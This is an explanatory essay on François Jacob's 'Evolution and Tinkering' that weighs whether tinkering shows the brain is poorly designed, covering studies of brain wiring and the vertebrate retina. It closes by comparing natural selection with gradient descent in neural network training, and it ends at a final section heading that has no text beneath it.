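# François Jacob's "Evolution and Tinkering" and the comparison of brains with trained neural networks

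## What did Jacob argue in "Evolution and Tinkering"?

François Jacob's *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977) is an essay about how natural selection produces new organs, molecules and species. Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer, who makes a workable object by altering and recombining parts already at hand, without a plan of the result. He thought this comparison was better than the one biologists had often made, to an engineer. His last example was the human brain. Jacob, a geneticist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, had shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for work on how cells control their genes. He gave the text as a lecture at Berkeley in March 1977, and *Science* printed it that June.

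Engineers build artificial neural networks, which are loosely modelled on networks of nerve cells, and set their connections with a procedure that steadily reduces a measured error. If the brain evolved through a long series of makeshift alterations, it may not resemble such a network or do its job as well as a brain could. Some later writers have concluded from Jacob's argument that the brain is badly designed, and Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, used the argument against neural network models of the brain. How far the essay supports them depends on what Jacob claimed and how much of his biology is still accepted.

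### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection occurs when organisms differ from one another, offspring tend to inherit their parents' differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Those variants then become more common. Natural selection tends to raise fitness, which is the expected reproductive success of an organism or variant. Jacob adds that selection both removes harmful mutations and, over millions of generations, accumulates useful ones into coordinated structures. Every intermediate form has to live and reproduce, so a lineage can't pause while its structures are rebuilt.

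An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength, or weight, adds up the results and passes a number on to other units. The weights usually start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless. Training produces a trained network by changing the weights using examples, such as correctly labeled photographs. A formula chosen in advance turns the network's errors on those examples into a single number, the loss, which is lower when the errors are smaller.

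Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the loss. The computer works out, for every weight *w*, how steeply the loss *L* would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It then shifts all the weights a little in the downhill direction:

new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is a small step size. With a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the weight drops by 0.02. The computer repeats this many times, usually on a small batch of examples each time. People choose the examples, the loss and the layout of the units, but not the individual weights.

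### The engineer and the tinkerer

Jacob gave three reasons for rejecting the comparison of evolution to an engineer. First, an engineer works to a plan and foresees the product. Second, an engineer has materials prepared for the job and machines designed solely for it. Third, a good engineer's products come close to the level of perfection that the technology of the time allows, whereas evolution, in Jacob's view, is "far from perfection".

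Jacob's point about perfection is his loosest. He judges engineers' work against the technology of their day but names no matching standard for organisms. He relies on Darwin's examples of imperfection, including the bee that dies from its own sting and the fir tree's wasted pollen, and on the number of extinct animal species. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson had estimated that number at around five hundred million, compared with a few million species alive today. Extinction is weak evidence of poor construction, because a species well suited to its surroundings can die out when they change.

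Jacob took the tinkerer from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, whose book *La Pensée sauvage* (1962) describes the *bricoleur*, a kind of odd-job man. As Swynghedauw (2012) recounts in *L'Évolution biologique, un superbe bricolage*, the bricoleur works from a mixed stock of leftovers from earlier building and demolition, kept because they might come in handy and not for any particular project. Lévi-Strauss used the figure in a theory of myth, which on his account assembles its structures out of remains in the same way. The *London Review of Books* piece *Wild Thought* points out that the bricoleur appears only briefly in the book. Jacob kept the stock of leftovers, dropped most of the rest, and removed more of the purpose. His human tinkerer, who turns a bicycle wheel into a roulette wheel and a broken chair into a radio cabinet, presumably wanted those things at some point, whereas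 evolution has no such goal when it produces a lung.

Jacob knew that comparing natural selection to a tinkerer was imperfect. "Natural selection has no analogy with any aspect of human behavior," he writes, and he offers the tinkerer only for someone who "wanted to play with a comparison". Earlier in the essay, he gives another warning that gets less attention. Many people, he says, have been tempted to explain cosmological, chemical, cultural, ideological or social change by a mechanism like natural selection, and he thinks the attempt is "condemned to fail from the outset" because the rules differ at each level of complexity. He does not mention neural network training, but the warning plainly applies to it. Anyone who wants to liken training to evolution has to show that the two processes work in similar ways, which a shared metaphor does not establish.

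### From the lung to the gene

The lung is Jacob's clearest example of an old part put to a new use. He follows the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's account, in which lungs began in freshwater fish living in stagnant, oxygen-poor pools. The fish began swallowing air and absorbing oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus, the tube that leads to the stomach. Because a larger surface absorbed more oxygen, selection favoured pouches in the wall, which enlarged into lungs.

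Jacob also used eyes to argue that tinkerers who face the same problem tend to end up with different solutions. Image-forming eyes have evolved many times, on at least three optical principles (pinhole, lens and multiple tubes). The octopus eye and the vertebrate eye both have a lens and work in almost the same way, but the light-sensitive cells point away from the light in the vertebrate retina and toward it in the octopus retina. Later research has found reuse inside the eye as well. Crystallins, the proteins of the lens, evolved repeatedly from soluble enzymes, according to Zhao, Svetec and Begun (2024), in *De Novo Genes*. Swynghedauw traces crystallins to heat-shock proteins, which protect a cell's other proteins under stress.

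Jacob thought molecules showed tinkering best. Proteins with different functions often share long stretches of amino acid sequence. He explained this by gene duplication, a hypothesis he credited to Norman Horowitz, Vernon Ingram and Susumu Ohno. A copying accident leaves an organism with two copies of a gene. One copy can keep doing the old job, which frees the other to accumulate mutations, and occasionally the altered protein does something new.

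He also argued that animals differ much less in their molecules than in how they use them. By his count, all vertebrates consist of at most 200 types of cell. Mammals differ from one another mostly in when, where and in what quantity their embryos make each protein, so mutations in the circuits that regulate genes can reshape an animal without any new chemistry. Jacob admitted that biologists knew very little about those circuits in complex organisms. Swynghedauw gives a later example, the snake venom crotamine, which descends from a peptide that kills bacteria. The gene duplicated, a mutation in a regulatory sequence switched the copy on in the jaw, and further mutations made the product more dangerous.

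Many biologists at first found the tinkering thesis blatantly obvious, according to the Embryo Project encyclopedia entry *"Evolution and Tinkering" (1977), by Francois Jacob*. Explicit references to the thesis became more common after 1983, when Walter Gehring's team in Basel discovered the homeobox, a stretch of DNA in genes that control the body plan of embryos. Scientists soon found the homeobox in animals from flies to humans. If anything, Jacob had understated how much genetic machinery very different animals share.

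### Genes from scratch

Jacob wrongly held that once life existed, new proteins had to come from old ones, because the chance of a functional protein appearing "de novo by random association of amino acids is practically zero". According to *New genes from non-coding sequence*, a 2015 review, biologists likewise regarded duplication, the fusion and splitting of genes and similar "bricolage" events as the only viable sources of new protein-coding genes. But exceptions were already turning up. *De novo gene birth* notes that in the same year as the essay, the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "overprinting" for genes that arise when a cell reads an existing stretch of DNA in a different way, which can produce an entirely new protein.

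In the early 2000s, researchers found clear cases of genes that had arisen from previously non-coding DNA. Weisman (2022), in *The Origins and Functions of De Novo Genes*, explains why such genes had seemed impossible. The reasoning had three premises: useful sequences are a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, non-coding DNA is a fair random sample of possible sequences, and evolution has had time to test only a modest number of them. If all three were true, a new gene would be very unlikely to arise from non-coding DNA. Since such genes exist, at least one premise must be false.

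Weisman suspects all three but puts most weight on the first. In one set of experiments, about 10 per cent of random DNA sequences could already start the reading of a gene in the bacterium *E. coli*, and in yeast the figure was 83 per cent. New proteins also don't need to be sophisticated. None of the new genes in Weisman's survey makes an enzyme or a molecular motor that works more or less alone. Most of them act by binding to something the cell already has. The yeast protein MDF1, for instance, turns down the genes for mating by binding to a regulator in place of its usual partner, which is missing. Weisman concludes that "even in inventing, evolution may yet be a tinkerer", but labels the general explanation as speculation, and the sample is small because the entry criteria were strict.

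Biologists have not settled how common such genes are. Zhao and colleagues report that most of the new genes in a typical genome still appear to come from duplication. Casola, Luria and colleagues (2025), in *De Novo Genes*, describe a dispute over genes that may have a role in the growth of the human brain. Some researchers first classed these genes as new in humans, and others then traced some of them back to mammals in general. Jacob's "practically zero" is therefore wrong, but his view that new genes usually come from duplication and alteration still holds, and even the exceptions seem to become useful by working through older parts.

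### Reuse, history and imperfection

Jacob argues that evolution reuses parts, that its products depend on history, and that its products are imperfect. He sometimes makes all three claims in the same paragraph, and people who cite him often treat them as one, but each needs separate evidence.

Reuse has the best support, with examples ranging from the lung to the homeobox. Path dependence is a stronger claim. It means that the result depends on the order of earlier steps as well as on the problem being solved. Jacob thought that simple objects owe more to physical constraints and complex ones more to history, and he concluded that life elsewhere had practically no chance of producing anything that looked human. The backward retina of vertebrates fits this view, but vertebrate and cephalopod eyes are also strikingly alike. Two groups of fish are a clearer example of different histories leading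 to the same outcome. Arctic codfish have an antifreeze protein whose gene arose from non-coding DNA about three million years ago. Weisman reports that Antarctic fish of a separate lineage have a protein with essentially the same sequence, but that part of their gene comes from an old gene for a protein-cutting enzyme. History matters less where few solutions work or where one of them is easy to reach.

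Neither reuse nor a long history implies that a part is imperfect. An enzyme reused in a lens, for example, may make a perfectly good lens. Jacob's most concrete evidence of a fault is the estimate that half of all human conceptions end in spontaneous abortion, many because the embryo has the wrong number of chromosomes. He presents this as an example of tinkering, but he identifies no old part in a new role to explain it. The fault could just as well lie in a mechanism that has always had the same job.

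### The brain as the final example

Jacob calls the brain our species' main adaptation but admits that what it is adapted to "is not clear at all". He says it evolved in a less integrated way than a wing did from a leg, with new structures added on top of old ones. Evolution added a neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, to the rhinencephalon (literally "smell brain") of lower mammals "rapidly, perhaps too rapidly". The neocortex took over intellectual activity. The older structure continued to handle emotions and internal organs, and the neocortex controls it only in part. "It is somewhat like adding a jet engine to an old horse cart," Jacob writes, and it is no surprise in either case that "accidents, difficulties, and conflicts can occur".

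This is an odd example of tinkering by Jacob's own standard. The lung is an altered oesophagus, whereas the cart in his image is still a cart, with something foreign added. His complaint is also narrower than later readers have made it. He describes poor coordination between intellect and emotion, which doesn't imply that the neocortex is bad at seeing, remembering or planning.

Jacob relied on the neuroscientist Paul MacLean for the anatomy, citing a 1949 paper and MacLean's term "the visceral brain". MacLean later expanded the scheme to three layers, inherited from reptiles, early mammals and recent mammals. He compared them to "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, a 2022 review, quotes this passage and calls the theory outdated and inaccurate.

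The layers in MacLean's scheme are older than it implies. Basal ganglia, the core of his reptilian layer, already existed in the earliest jawed fish, according to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*. Reptiles have counterparts of the mammalian structures that the scheme denied them, and the differences are in size and proportion, according to *Art therapy and neuroscience* (2024). *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* (2022) traces the neocortex's basic connections, sensory and motor maps, and functions back to the origin of vertebrates. The older parts of the brain also kept evolving. *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures* (2014) contrasts MacLean's picture of a primitive emotional system with findings that emotion contributes to social decisions and to understanding other minds.

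Scientists still disagree about whether evolution has added new brain regions. *Brain changes with evolution*, a note to the book *How Emotions Are Made*, cites the neuroscientist Barbara Finlay for the view that none have appeared since the first nocturnal mammals, and other scientists who believe they have found regions unique to humans or to primates. The note firmly states that anatomy does not support the idea of a cortex that holds an emotional brain in check. The neocortex and the limbic system do differ in their wiring, however. A study led by Nabil Imam of the Georgia Institute of Technology, reported in The Debrief's *Lizard Brain*, found that the neocortex preserves spatial relationships, so that neighbouring points in the visual world connect to neighbouring parts of the cortex, while the limbic system has more diffuse connections that suit broad associations. Imam interprets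 this as two systems wired for different kinds of computation, which is a division of labour rather than evidence of poor design.

The correction makes the brain a better example of reuse than Jacob's own account did. Only mammals have a six-layered neocortex, but *Comparative Principles for Next-Generation Neuroscience* (2019) describes its circuits as adaptations of existing ones, with input and output cells that match cells in the differently arranged brains of birds. This also fits Jacob's claim about history, since related cells ended up in different architectures in different lineages. But the correction removes the basis for his jet engine analogy. Jacob expected conflict between reason and emotion because he thought a new organ sat on top of an old one. Without that anatomy, any claim that the two are badly coordinated needs evidence from how brains actually perform.

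## Does tinkering show that the brain is far from an optimal design?

Without MacLean's layers, the case for a badly designed brain has to rest on a more general argument that doesn't depend on anatomy. Natural selection favours a change only if it helps when it appears, but a lineage can reach some better designs only through intermediates that are worse than its current design. An evolved brain is therefore probably at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves although a better one exists further away. In *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* (2026), the economist Jason Collins compares this to a mountain climb in which each change that spreads takes the climber uphill, and the climber can end up on a minor peak separated from a higher one by a valley. The argument relies on path dependence, because the peak the climber reaches depends on where the climb began.

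### Crossing a valley

Suppose the members of an asexual population have a fitness of 1.00. Two mutations together would raise it to 1.10, but the first one alone lowers it to 0.95. Carriers of the first mutation leave 95 offspring for every 100 that the others leave, so their numbers relative to the rest halve roughly every 14 generations. The possible gain to 1.10 doesn't slow this decline, because selection acts only on organisms that already exist.

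A harmful mutation can still spread by luck if the population is small. Motoo Kimura's standard formula gives the probability *P* that one new mutation eventually takes over a population of *N* organisms, where *s* is the difference in fitness:

*P* = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

With *s* = −0.05, the probability is about 6 per cent in a population of 10, compared with 10 per cent for a mutation with no effect. In a population of 100 it is about 1 in 200,000, and in a population of 1,000 it is effectively zero.

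Large populations have another way across, because the second mutation may occur in a carrier of the first before that lineage dies out. At a fitness of 0.95, one carrier founds a lineage of about 20 organisms in total. Suppose each mutation has a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring at each birth. A useful mutation's chance of spreading through the population is about 2*s*, a rule of thumb that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007). An organism with both mutations therefore has about a 20 per cent chance that its descendants will become the majority. Multiplying these numbers gives each new carrier of the first mutation a 4 in 100 million chance of starting a successful crossing. A population of a million would need about 2.5 billion generations to cross. A billion bacteria would need 2.5 million generations, which is less than 300 years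 if they divide every hour.

Animals with large brains have smaller populations than bacteria and reproduce more slowly, so they usually stay at a local optimum when the first mutation towards a better design is harmful. This barrier can disappear if the environment changes so that the first mutation does no harm for a while, or if gene duplication supplies a spare copy that can pass through useless forms.

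Even without a fitness valley to cross, evolution is slow to assemble parts that depend on each other. Yudkowsky takes a mutation B that gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only in organisms that already have mutation A. While 1 per cent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. In practice, B has to wait until A is common. A programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. This explains the engineer's advantage better than Jacob's remark about perfection does, because selection can't design interdependent parts together.

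This argument shows that a population can get stuck, but not how much fitness it loses as a result. The example assumes that the better design has a fitness of 1.10, but the argument would also work with 1.001. The claim that the brain is "far from optimal" therefore needs separate evidence. The peaks are also peaks of fitness, so a brain could be the best possible for leaving descendants and still be bad at remembering telephone numbers.

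### The mind as a kluge

The psychologist Gary Marcus sees plenty of evidence that the human mind is far from an optimal design. In *Kluge* (2008), named after the word for a clumsy arrangement that works well enough, he calls the mind a "clumsy, cobbled together contraption". His best example is memory. A computer stores each item at an address and retrieves it directly from there, which Marcus calls postal-code memory. People have to find memories through cues, which is much less reliable. In *Cognitive Humility*, Marcus (2011) traces almost all the mind's limits to this mismatch between good storage and poor retrieval. People can recognise school yearbook photographs decades later, yet they often can't recall a memory when they want it, and eyewitnesses get things wrong. Marcus grants that postal-code memory would have been very useful to our ancestors, but "evolution never discovered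 the right part of the mountain range".

David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, makes a similar case from the brain's layout. In Big Think's *No Engineer Would Have Designed the Human Brain the Way It Is*, Linden cites Jacob's tinkerer and calls the engineering "completely insane". He points out that people have two visual systems, one conscious and one not, and two auditory systems. The brain has to merge the two streams before it can produce behaviour.

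Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, both quoted in How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, go further and conclude that machines could be far more intelligent than we are. Yudkowsky thinks people place the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, when the two are almost at the same point. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes humans as probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argues that we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were optimally adapted to it. This argument is about timing, since the first species to cross a threshold has probably only just crossed it, and that would be true even if evolution never got stuck.

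Collins accepts that evolution is path dependent and that nobody would have designed some of our mental structures. But he objects that Marcus is too quick to treat an error as evidence of a kluge. An apparent flaw might also be an adaptation whose purpose isn't obvious, a tradeoff that lets the mind do something else well, or a once useful habit that works badly in a modern environment. Marcus rarely rules these out or traces the evolutionary path that supposedly produced the flaw.

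Collins also thinks that Marcus measures the mind against perfection. Judging postal-code memory requires knowing how much storage it needs, what resources that storage uses and how long a search would take. Such a memory also can't retrieve anything without its address. A person who meets a half-familiar face in the street has only the face, and a memory that works from cues suits that problem rather well. Collins also cites an experiment by Jeffrey Elman (1993), who trained a neural network on grammar. The network failed to pick up core concepts when it had an extensive memory from the start. It did better when Elman first made it forget everything after a few words and then gradually relaxed the limit. One network learning grammar is thin evidence about people, but it shows that more memory isn't automatically better.

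Linden's doubled systems are open to the same reply. In *Selection, Tinkering, and Emergence in Complex Networks*, Solé, Ferrer-Cancho and colleagues discuss degeneracy, in which structurally different parts can do the same job. They link it closely to tinkering and credit it with much of the toughness of living things, which often survive the loss of a whole gene with little or no ill effect. Two visual systems may be a mess, a safeguard or both, and their number alone doesn't show which.

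### How well is the brain wired?

Wiring is a better test because researchers can state the measure and calculate the optimum. Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so a brain could save both by keeping connected parts close together. Several early studies concluded that brains do this so well that any rearrangement of the parts would lengthen the wiring, but they looked only at small sets of parts, such as 11 areas of the macaque monkey's prefrontal cortex.

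Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, searched for layouts of 95 macaque cortical areas and 277 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* that would need less wire. Their program rearranged the parts but kept every connection. It cut total wiring length by up to 32 per cent in the macaque and 48 per cent in the worm. The macaque figure somewhat overstates the possible saving, because cortical areas differ greatly in size and a large one won't fit into a small one's place. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed swaps only between areas within 5 per cent of each other in size, the saving fell to 12.5 per cent.

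They then left the parts where they were and replaced the connections with the same number of the shortest possible ones. This saved almost half the macaque's wiring, but signals had to take more steps. The average shortest route between two areas rose from 1.9 connections to 2.45, and in the worm it rose from 4.0 to 36.9. Each extra step adds delay, noise and another chance of losing the signal.

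The benefit of short routes only partly explains the brain's extra wire. It is a good reason to have the long connections, but not to place their two ends so far apart, because moving the parts wouldn't change the number of steps in a route. Short routes are also easy to get, since randomly connected networks of the same size have them too.

The result is also a problem for the local-optimum argument. Of all possible swaps of two macaque areas, 29 per cent shortened the wiring. If the brain were at a local optimum for wiring length, and a swap counted as a small change, no swap would shorten it. A swap is probably a very large change for a developing embryo, and selection was probably acting on much more than wiring length.

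Hayward, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics*, ran the first such test on humans, using brain scans of 280 young adults. Rearranging 82 regions shortened the wiring by 21.6 per cent on average, but by just 3.4 per cent when regions could swap only with others of similar volume. The team also simulated activity in the real and rearranged brains, treating each region as a simple oscillator. In 78 per cent of people, the rearranged brain switched less readily between coordinated and independent activity. Hayward and colleagues think this switching helps cognition, which would give the real layout an advantage despite its longer wiring. That remains a hypothesis, since nobody can test how well a person with a rearranged brain would think.

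The brain's layout does not minimize the length of wiring needed for its connections. But in primates, rearranging it could save only between a few per cent and about a third of that length, and the more realistic tests give the smaller figures.

### The backward retina

Marcus and many others also cite the vertebrate retina as a flaw, although Jacob presented it only as different from the octopus's. Light has to pass through layers of nerve cells before it reaches the cells that detect it, and the nerve fibres have to leave through the retina, which creates a blind spot.

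Vision researchers have found several advantages in this arrangement. Kröger and Biehlmaier (2009), in *Space-saving advantage of an inverted retina*, agree that the nerve layers scatter some light, but conclude that the inverted retina is better for saving space, especially in small eyes. According to *Macular Pigment and Its Contribution to Vision*, the light-detecting cells face backwards because they have to touch a layer of pigment cells that feeds them, restores their light-sensitive chemical and recycles their worn-out tips. The light-detecting cells renew these tips completely every ten days. Baden and Nilsson (2022), in *Is our retina really upside down?*, argue that the inverted design offers many benefits that evolution might never have exploited if the retina had started out the other way round.

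The nerve layers may also degrade the image less than they appear to. Erez Ribak and Amichai Labin built a computer model of the retina's Müller cells, funnel-shaped support cells that run through those layers. In SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina*, they report that the cells collect light arriving through the centre of the pupil and guide it to the cones, which detect colour. Stray light goes to the more sensitive rods, and the image gets sharper. National Geographic's *Living optic fibres bypass the retina's incompetent design* treats the same cells as an ingenious repair to a ludicrous layout. The two accounts differ mainly on whether the original layout was a mistake, rather than on how well the eye works now.

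Some scientists still think the backward retina of vertebrates is a design flaw. *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023), a post on the Human Evolution Blog, notes that the tapetum, the reflective layer that makes a cat's eyes shine at night, has evolved dozens of times in vertebrates, and interprets this as compensation for the backward retina. But an animal hunting in the dark would presumably benefit from a reflective layer whichever way its retina faced. *A neuromorphic bionic eye with filter-free color vision* lists light loss and the blind spot as things to improve, but rates the human retina well above current camera sensors.

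A newer hypothesis would make the retina an even better example of tinkering. *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry* proposes that our retinas descend from a single light-sensitive organ on top of the head of a burrowing ancestor, and that vertebrate vision arose by joining and repurposing existing circuits. An outside expert told Zimmer (2026), reporting for the *New York Times*, that "the jury is still out". Baden and Nilsson, who are among the scientists behind the hypothesis, are also among the firmest defenders of the retina's design. The two positions are compatible because a makeshift history can still produce a good design.

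### Good engineering and physical limits

The systems biologist Uri Alon's essay *Biological Networks* (2003), subtitled "The Tinkerer as an Engineer", describes biochemical circuits in cells that evolved by random tinkering and nevertheless follow principles of good engineering. They are modular, they tolerate imprecise components, and they reuse the same few small circuit patterns. These examples show that we can't infer bad engineering from tinkering alone, but because the circuits are made of genes and proteins rather than nerve cells, they don't show that the brain is well designed. Solé and colleagues add that engineers' own networks look like a tinkerer's work once they are large enough.

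Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, makes the much stronger claim that the brain is already close to the physical limit of energy efficiency. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 0.02 electronvolts at body temperature. But Cannell argues that erasing a bit reliably takes roughly one electronvolt, and that sending signals along wires also takes an unavoidable amount of energy. He was arguing against the view, which he attributes to Yudkowsky, that the brain falls short of the limit by a factor of about a million.

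Critics replied that the laws of physics don't require a computer to throw away all the energy that represents a bit, and set no minimum on the energy needed to move a bit. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use much less energy. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional, irreversible computers, the only kind that people know how to build at scale, and conceded that he should have said so more consistently. This qualification makes his claim easier to defend but much narrower.

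A more damaging objection than the one about reversible computing is that a brain has to grow from cells, fit through a birth canal and run on food, constraints that a data centre doesn't face. Even if the brain uses energy as efficiently as possible under those constraints, a machine without them can be larger, use far more power and copy what it has learned. Cannell agrees that human technology escapes some of biology's limits, and he considers his case for the efficiency of the brain's "software" (its methods of learning and reasoning) weaker than his case for its energy efficiency.

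### Which kind of optimum?

Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* offers a more careful test of when people can expect to beat evolution, and applies it to proposals for enhancing human beings. As quoted in *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, the test is to ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Circumstances may have changed since the trait evolved, people may value something that selection didn't favour, or evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement. Only the last answer depends on tinkering. According to an essay from IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, evolution may be unable to produce an improvement because a species is stuck at a local optimum or lacks the means to make something like a titanium skeleton.

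Much of the disagreement about the brain comes from asking this question about different things. One is how efficiently the brain uses energy and space. Selection has had a very long time to improve this efficiency, often through small changes that each helped immediately, so the tinkering argument gives little reason to expect enormous waste. The wiring studies found moderate waste at most. Efficiency also differs from performance. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* concludes that faster and more reliable nerve cells will probably use more energy, so a brain that uses very little energy may do so partly because it does less.

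The tinkering argument applies most directly to the tasks that decided whether our ancestors survived and reproduced, such as finding food, recognising faces and judging other people. Selection favoured brains that were good at these tasks, but it could have become stuck before reaching better ones. No one knows how much better they might have been. Marcus's examples don't show this, because he compares human memory with a computer's rather than with another memory that an animal could have grown and supplied with energy.

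There is no reason to expect the brain to be close to the best possible design for proving theorems or writing software, because no ancestor had more children for being good at either. That would be true even if evolution had worked like Jacob's engineer. Marcus himself, in Emerj's *What Our Brains are Good at, and Bad at*, describes the brain as suited to our past and not to our present. Yudkowsky and Bostrom may well be right that machines could become much better than us at this kind of work, but the tinkering argument adds little to their case. The better reasons are that selection never favored skill at such work and that machines are free of the limits on a brain's size and energy, and the best evidence is how well machines perform.

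## Is gradient descent a tinkerer too?

Gradient descent, not an engineer, sets a trained network's weights. It makes a long series of small changes to whatever weights are already there, without a plan of the finished arrangement. People who contrast the brain with a trained network usually treat only the brain as tinkered, yet this process sounds a lot like Jacob's tinkerer. Jacob also warned against seeing natural selection in other kinds of change just because they resemble it, so the comparison has to start with what each process does in a single step.

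### One step of selection and one of training

In 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande published an equation for how selection changes several traits at once:

change in mean traits = **G** × β

Here β is a list of slopes, one for each trait, giving how steeply fitness rises with that trait while the others stay the same. (Strictly, they are slopes of the logarithm of the population's average fitness.) **G** is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries give the variation in each trait, and the other entries give how far two traits vary together because they share genes.

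The gradient descent update has almost the same form:

change in weights = η × (−slope of the loss)

If we treat fitness as negative loss, the term in brackets is β. Selection multiplies β by the available variation, while gradient descent multiplies it by a step size.

Suppose β = (0.2, 0.5), so that raising the second trait would help more than raising the first. The population has heritable variation of 0.1 in the first trait and none in the second. Selection changes the average traits by (0.1 × 0.2, 0 × 0.5), or (0.02, 0), while gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves by (0.02, 0.05). Selection, like a tinkerer, can use only the variation at hand, so it makes no progress on the more important trait until mutation supplies variation in it.

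Shared genes can push a trait in the wrong direction. If both traits have a variation of 0.1, but the genes that raise one tend to lower the other, so that the shared entry in **G** is −0.06, the first trait changes by 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.06 × 0.5 = −0.01. It falls even though a rise would help, because selection for a higher second trait also lowers the first. Plain gradient descent doesn't have this constraint. It can change every weight at every step, and a weight stays the same only if its slope is zero or an engineer has frozen it.

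### When mutation and selection amount to gradient descent

Lande's equation describes the average result of selection, but the mutations that supply the variation are random. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that random mutation and selection can amount to gradient descent. At each step, their procedure mutates a single network by adding a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the loss doesn't rise, the procedure keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by Δ*L*, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−*k*Δ*L*), where a larger *k* means stricter selection, and otherwise restores the old weights.

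Mutations that happen to point downhill survive more often than mutations that point uphill, so the network drifts downhill. In the limit of very small mutations, the average path is the path of gradient descent with this step size:

η = *k*σ² / 2

Any single run also wanders randomly around that path. If the procedure rejects every harmful mutation, the average still moves straight downhill, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

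The proof applies to any network layout. Whitelam and colleagues checked it on a network with 90 weights learning a sine wave, where the average of 1,000 runs closely followed gradient descent, and on a deeper network with 7,489 weights, where the average of 100 runs did too. The match fails when mutations are large, and the proof excludes schemes in which networks in a population influence one another or mutations change a network's layout. The result shows that a process can follow a slope without calculating it, but it doesn't show that real evolution is gradient descent, because real evolution has populations, sex and changes of layout.

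Calculating the slope saves a great deal of effort, though. By the same formulas, when the procedure rejects every harmful mutation, each attempt moves the network downhill by about 0.4σ on average. In the deeper network, a mutation changes 7,489 weights at once and has a length of about 87σ, so less than half a per cent of that length is downhill progress. A gradient descent step goes entirely downhill because it uses each weight's own slope. The gap widens with the square root of the number of weights, and at a billion weights only about 1 part in 80,000 of a mutation's length would be downhill progress.

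### Where the comparison breaks down

Gradient descent usually starts from random weights, with no old parts, whereas evolution always starts with an animal that already lives and reproduces. A half-trained network can be useless for as long as somebody pays for the computer time. If the run goes badly, engineers can delete the network, choose another layout and start again, which no lineage can do.

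Evolution also controls a brain's connections much less directly than gradient descent controls a network's weights. A human genome has about three billion letters, while Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, put the number of adjustable connections in the brain at over 100 trillion. Selection changes the instructions for growing a brain, and growth and learning set the connections, which are too numerous for selection to set one by one.

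The philosopher Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, thought selection and learning were nevertheless alike in a more important respect. Natural selection puts whatever structures are available to any use they can serve, rather than defining the jobs first and then finding structures to do them. Dennett expected learning to be similarly opportunistic, and found signs of this in the small neural networks of the 1980s. A unit might be active whenever the network was processing dogs, and so look like its symbol for a dog. Yet the network still recognised dogs almost as well after researchers disabled that unit. When they kept such units and disabled the ones with no apparent meaning, the network stopped working.

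Hasson and colleagues argue that brains and modern artificial networks both fit themselves to the world through repeated adjustment, as evolution does, without discovering the rules behind what they see. One example is a face recognition network with 140 million weights, trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It can recognise strangers because almost any new face lies between faces in its training images. If those images excluded East Asian faces, the network would be worse at telling East Asian people apart. Its skill therefore depends heavily on the examples, and Hasson and colleagues think people are wrong to attribute such results to elegant design. This is a good argument that training is blind, but it doesn't show that training reuses old parts, which is the other half of tinkering.

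Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to comparing gradient descent to evolution. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI with the general abilities of a person), he compares the program code that engineers write to the human genome, training to what a person learns in a lifetime, and the trained network to how an adult thinks. He calls this "intelligent design, not evolution" because engineers take the place of evolution.

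Byrnes argues that automated search is good at designing things that are very complicated but quick to run, such as a program that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles but can take weeks to run, so it makes sense for people to design them, and people invented all the well-known ones. He therefore thought it unlikely that an automated search would produce a general AI whose programmers had no idea how it worked. Large language models have weakened that forecast, because training produced most of what happens inside them and their engineers are still trying to understand it.

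Byrnes's comparison is still the better one, and it is compatible with Dennett's point. Byrnes matches gradient descent with learning, which is where Dennett expected opportunism. Engineers design the network's architecture, the loss and the training method, and gradient descent uses whatever is available within those limits.

Natural selection is harder to find inside the network itself. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, started from "circuit Darwinism", the idea that circuits, or groups of units that do a job together, compete to survive training. The writer now thinks this skips the difficult part, which is defining a circuit and its environment, because the predictions depend on those definitions.

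### Old parts in new jobs

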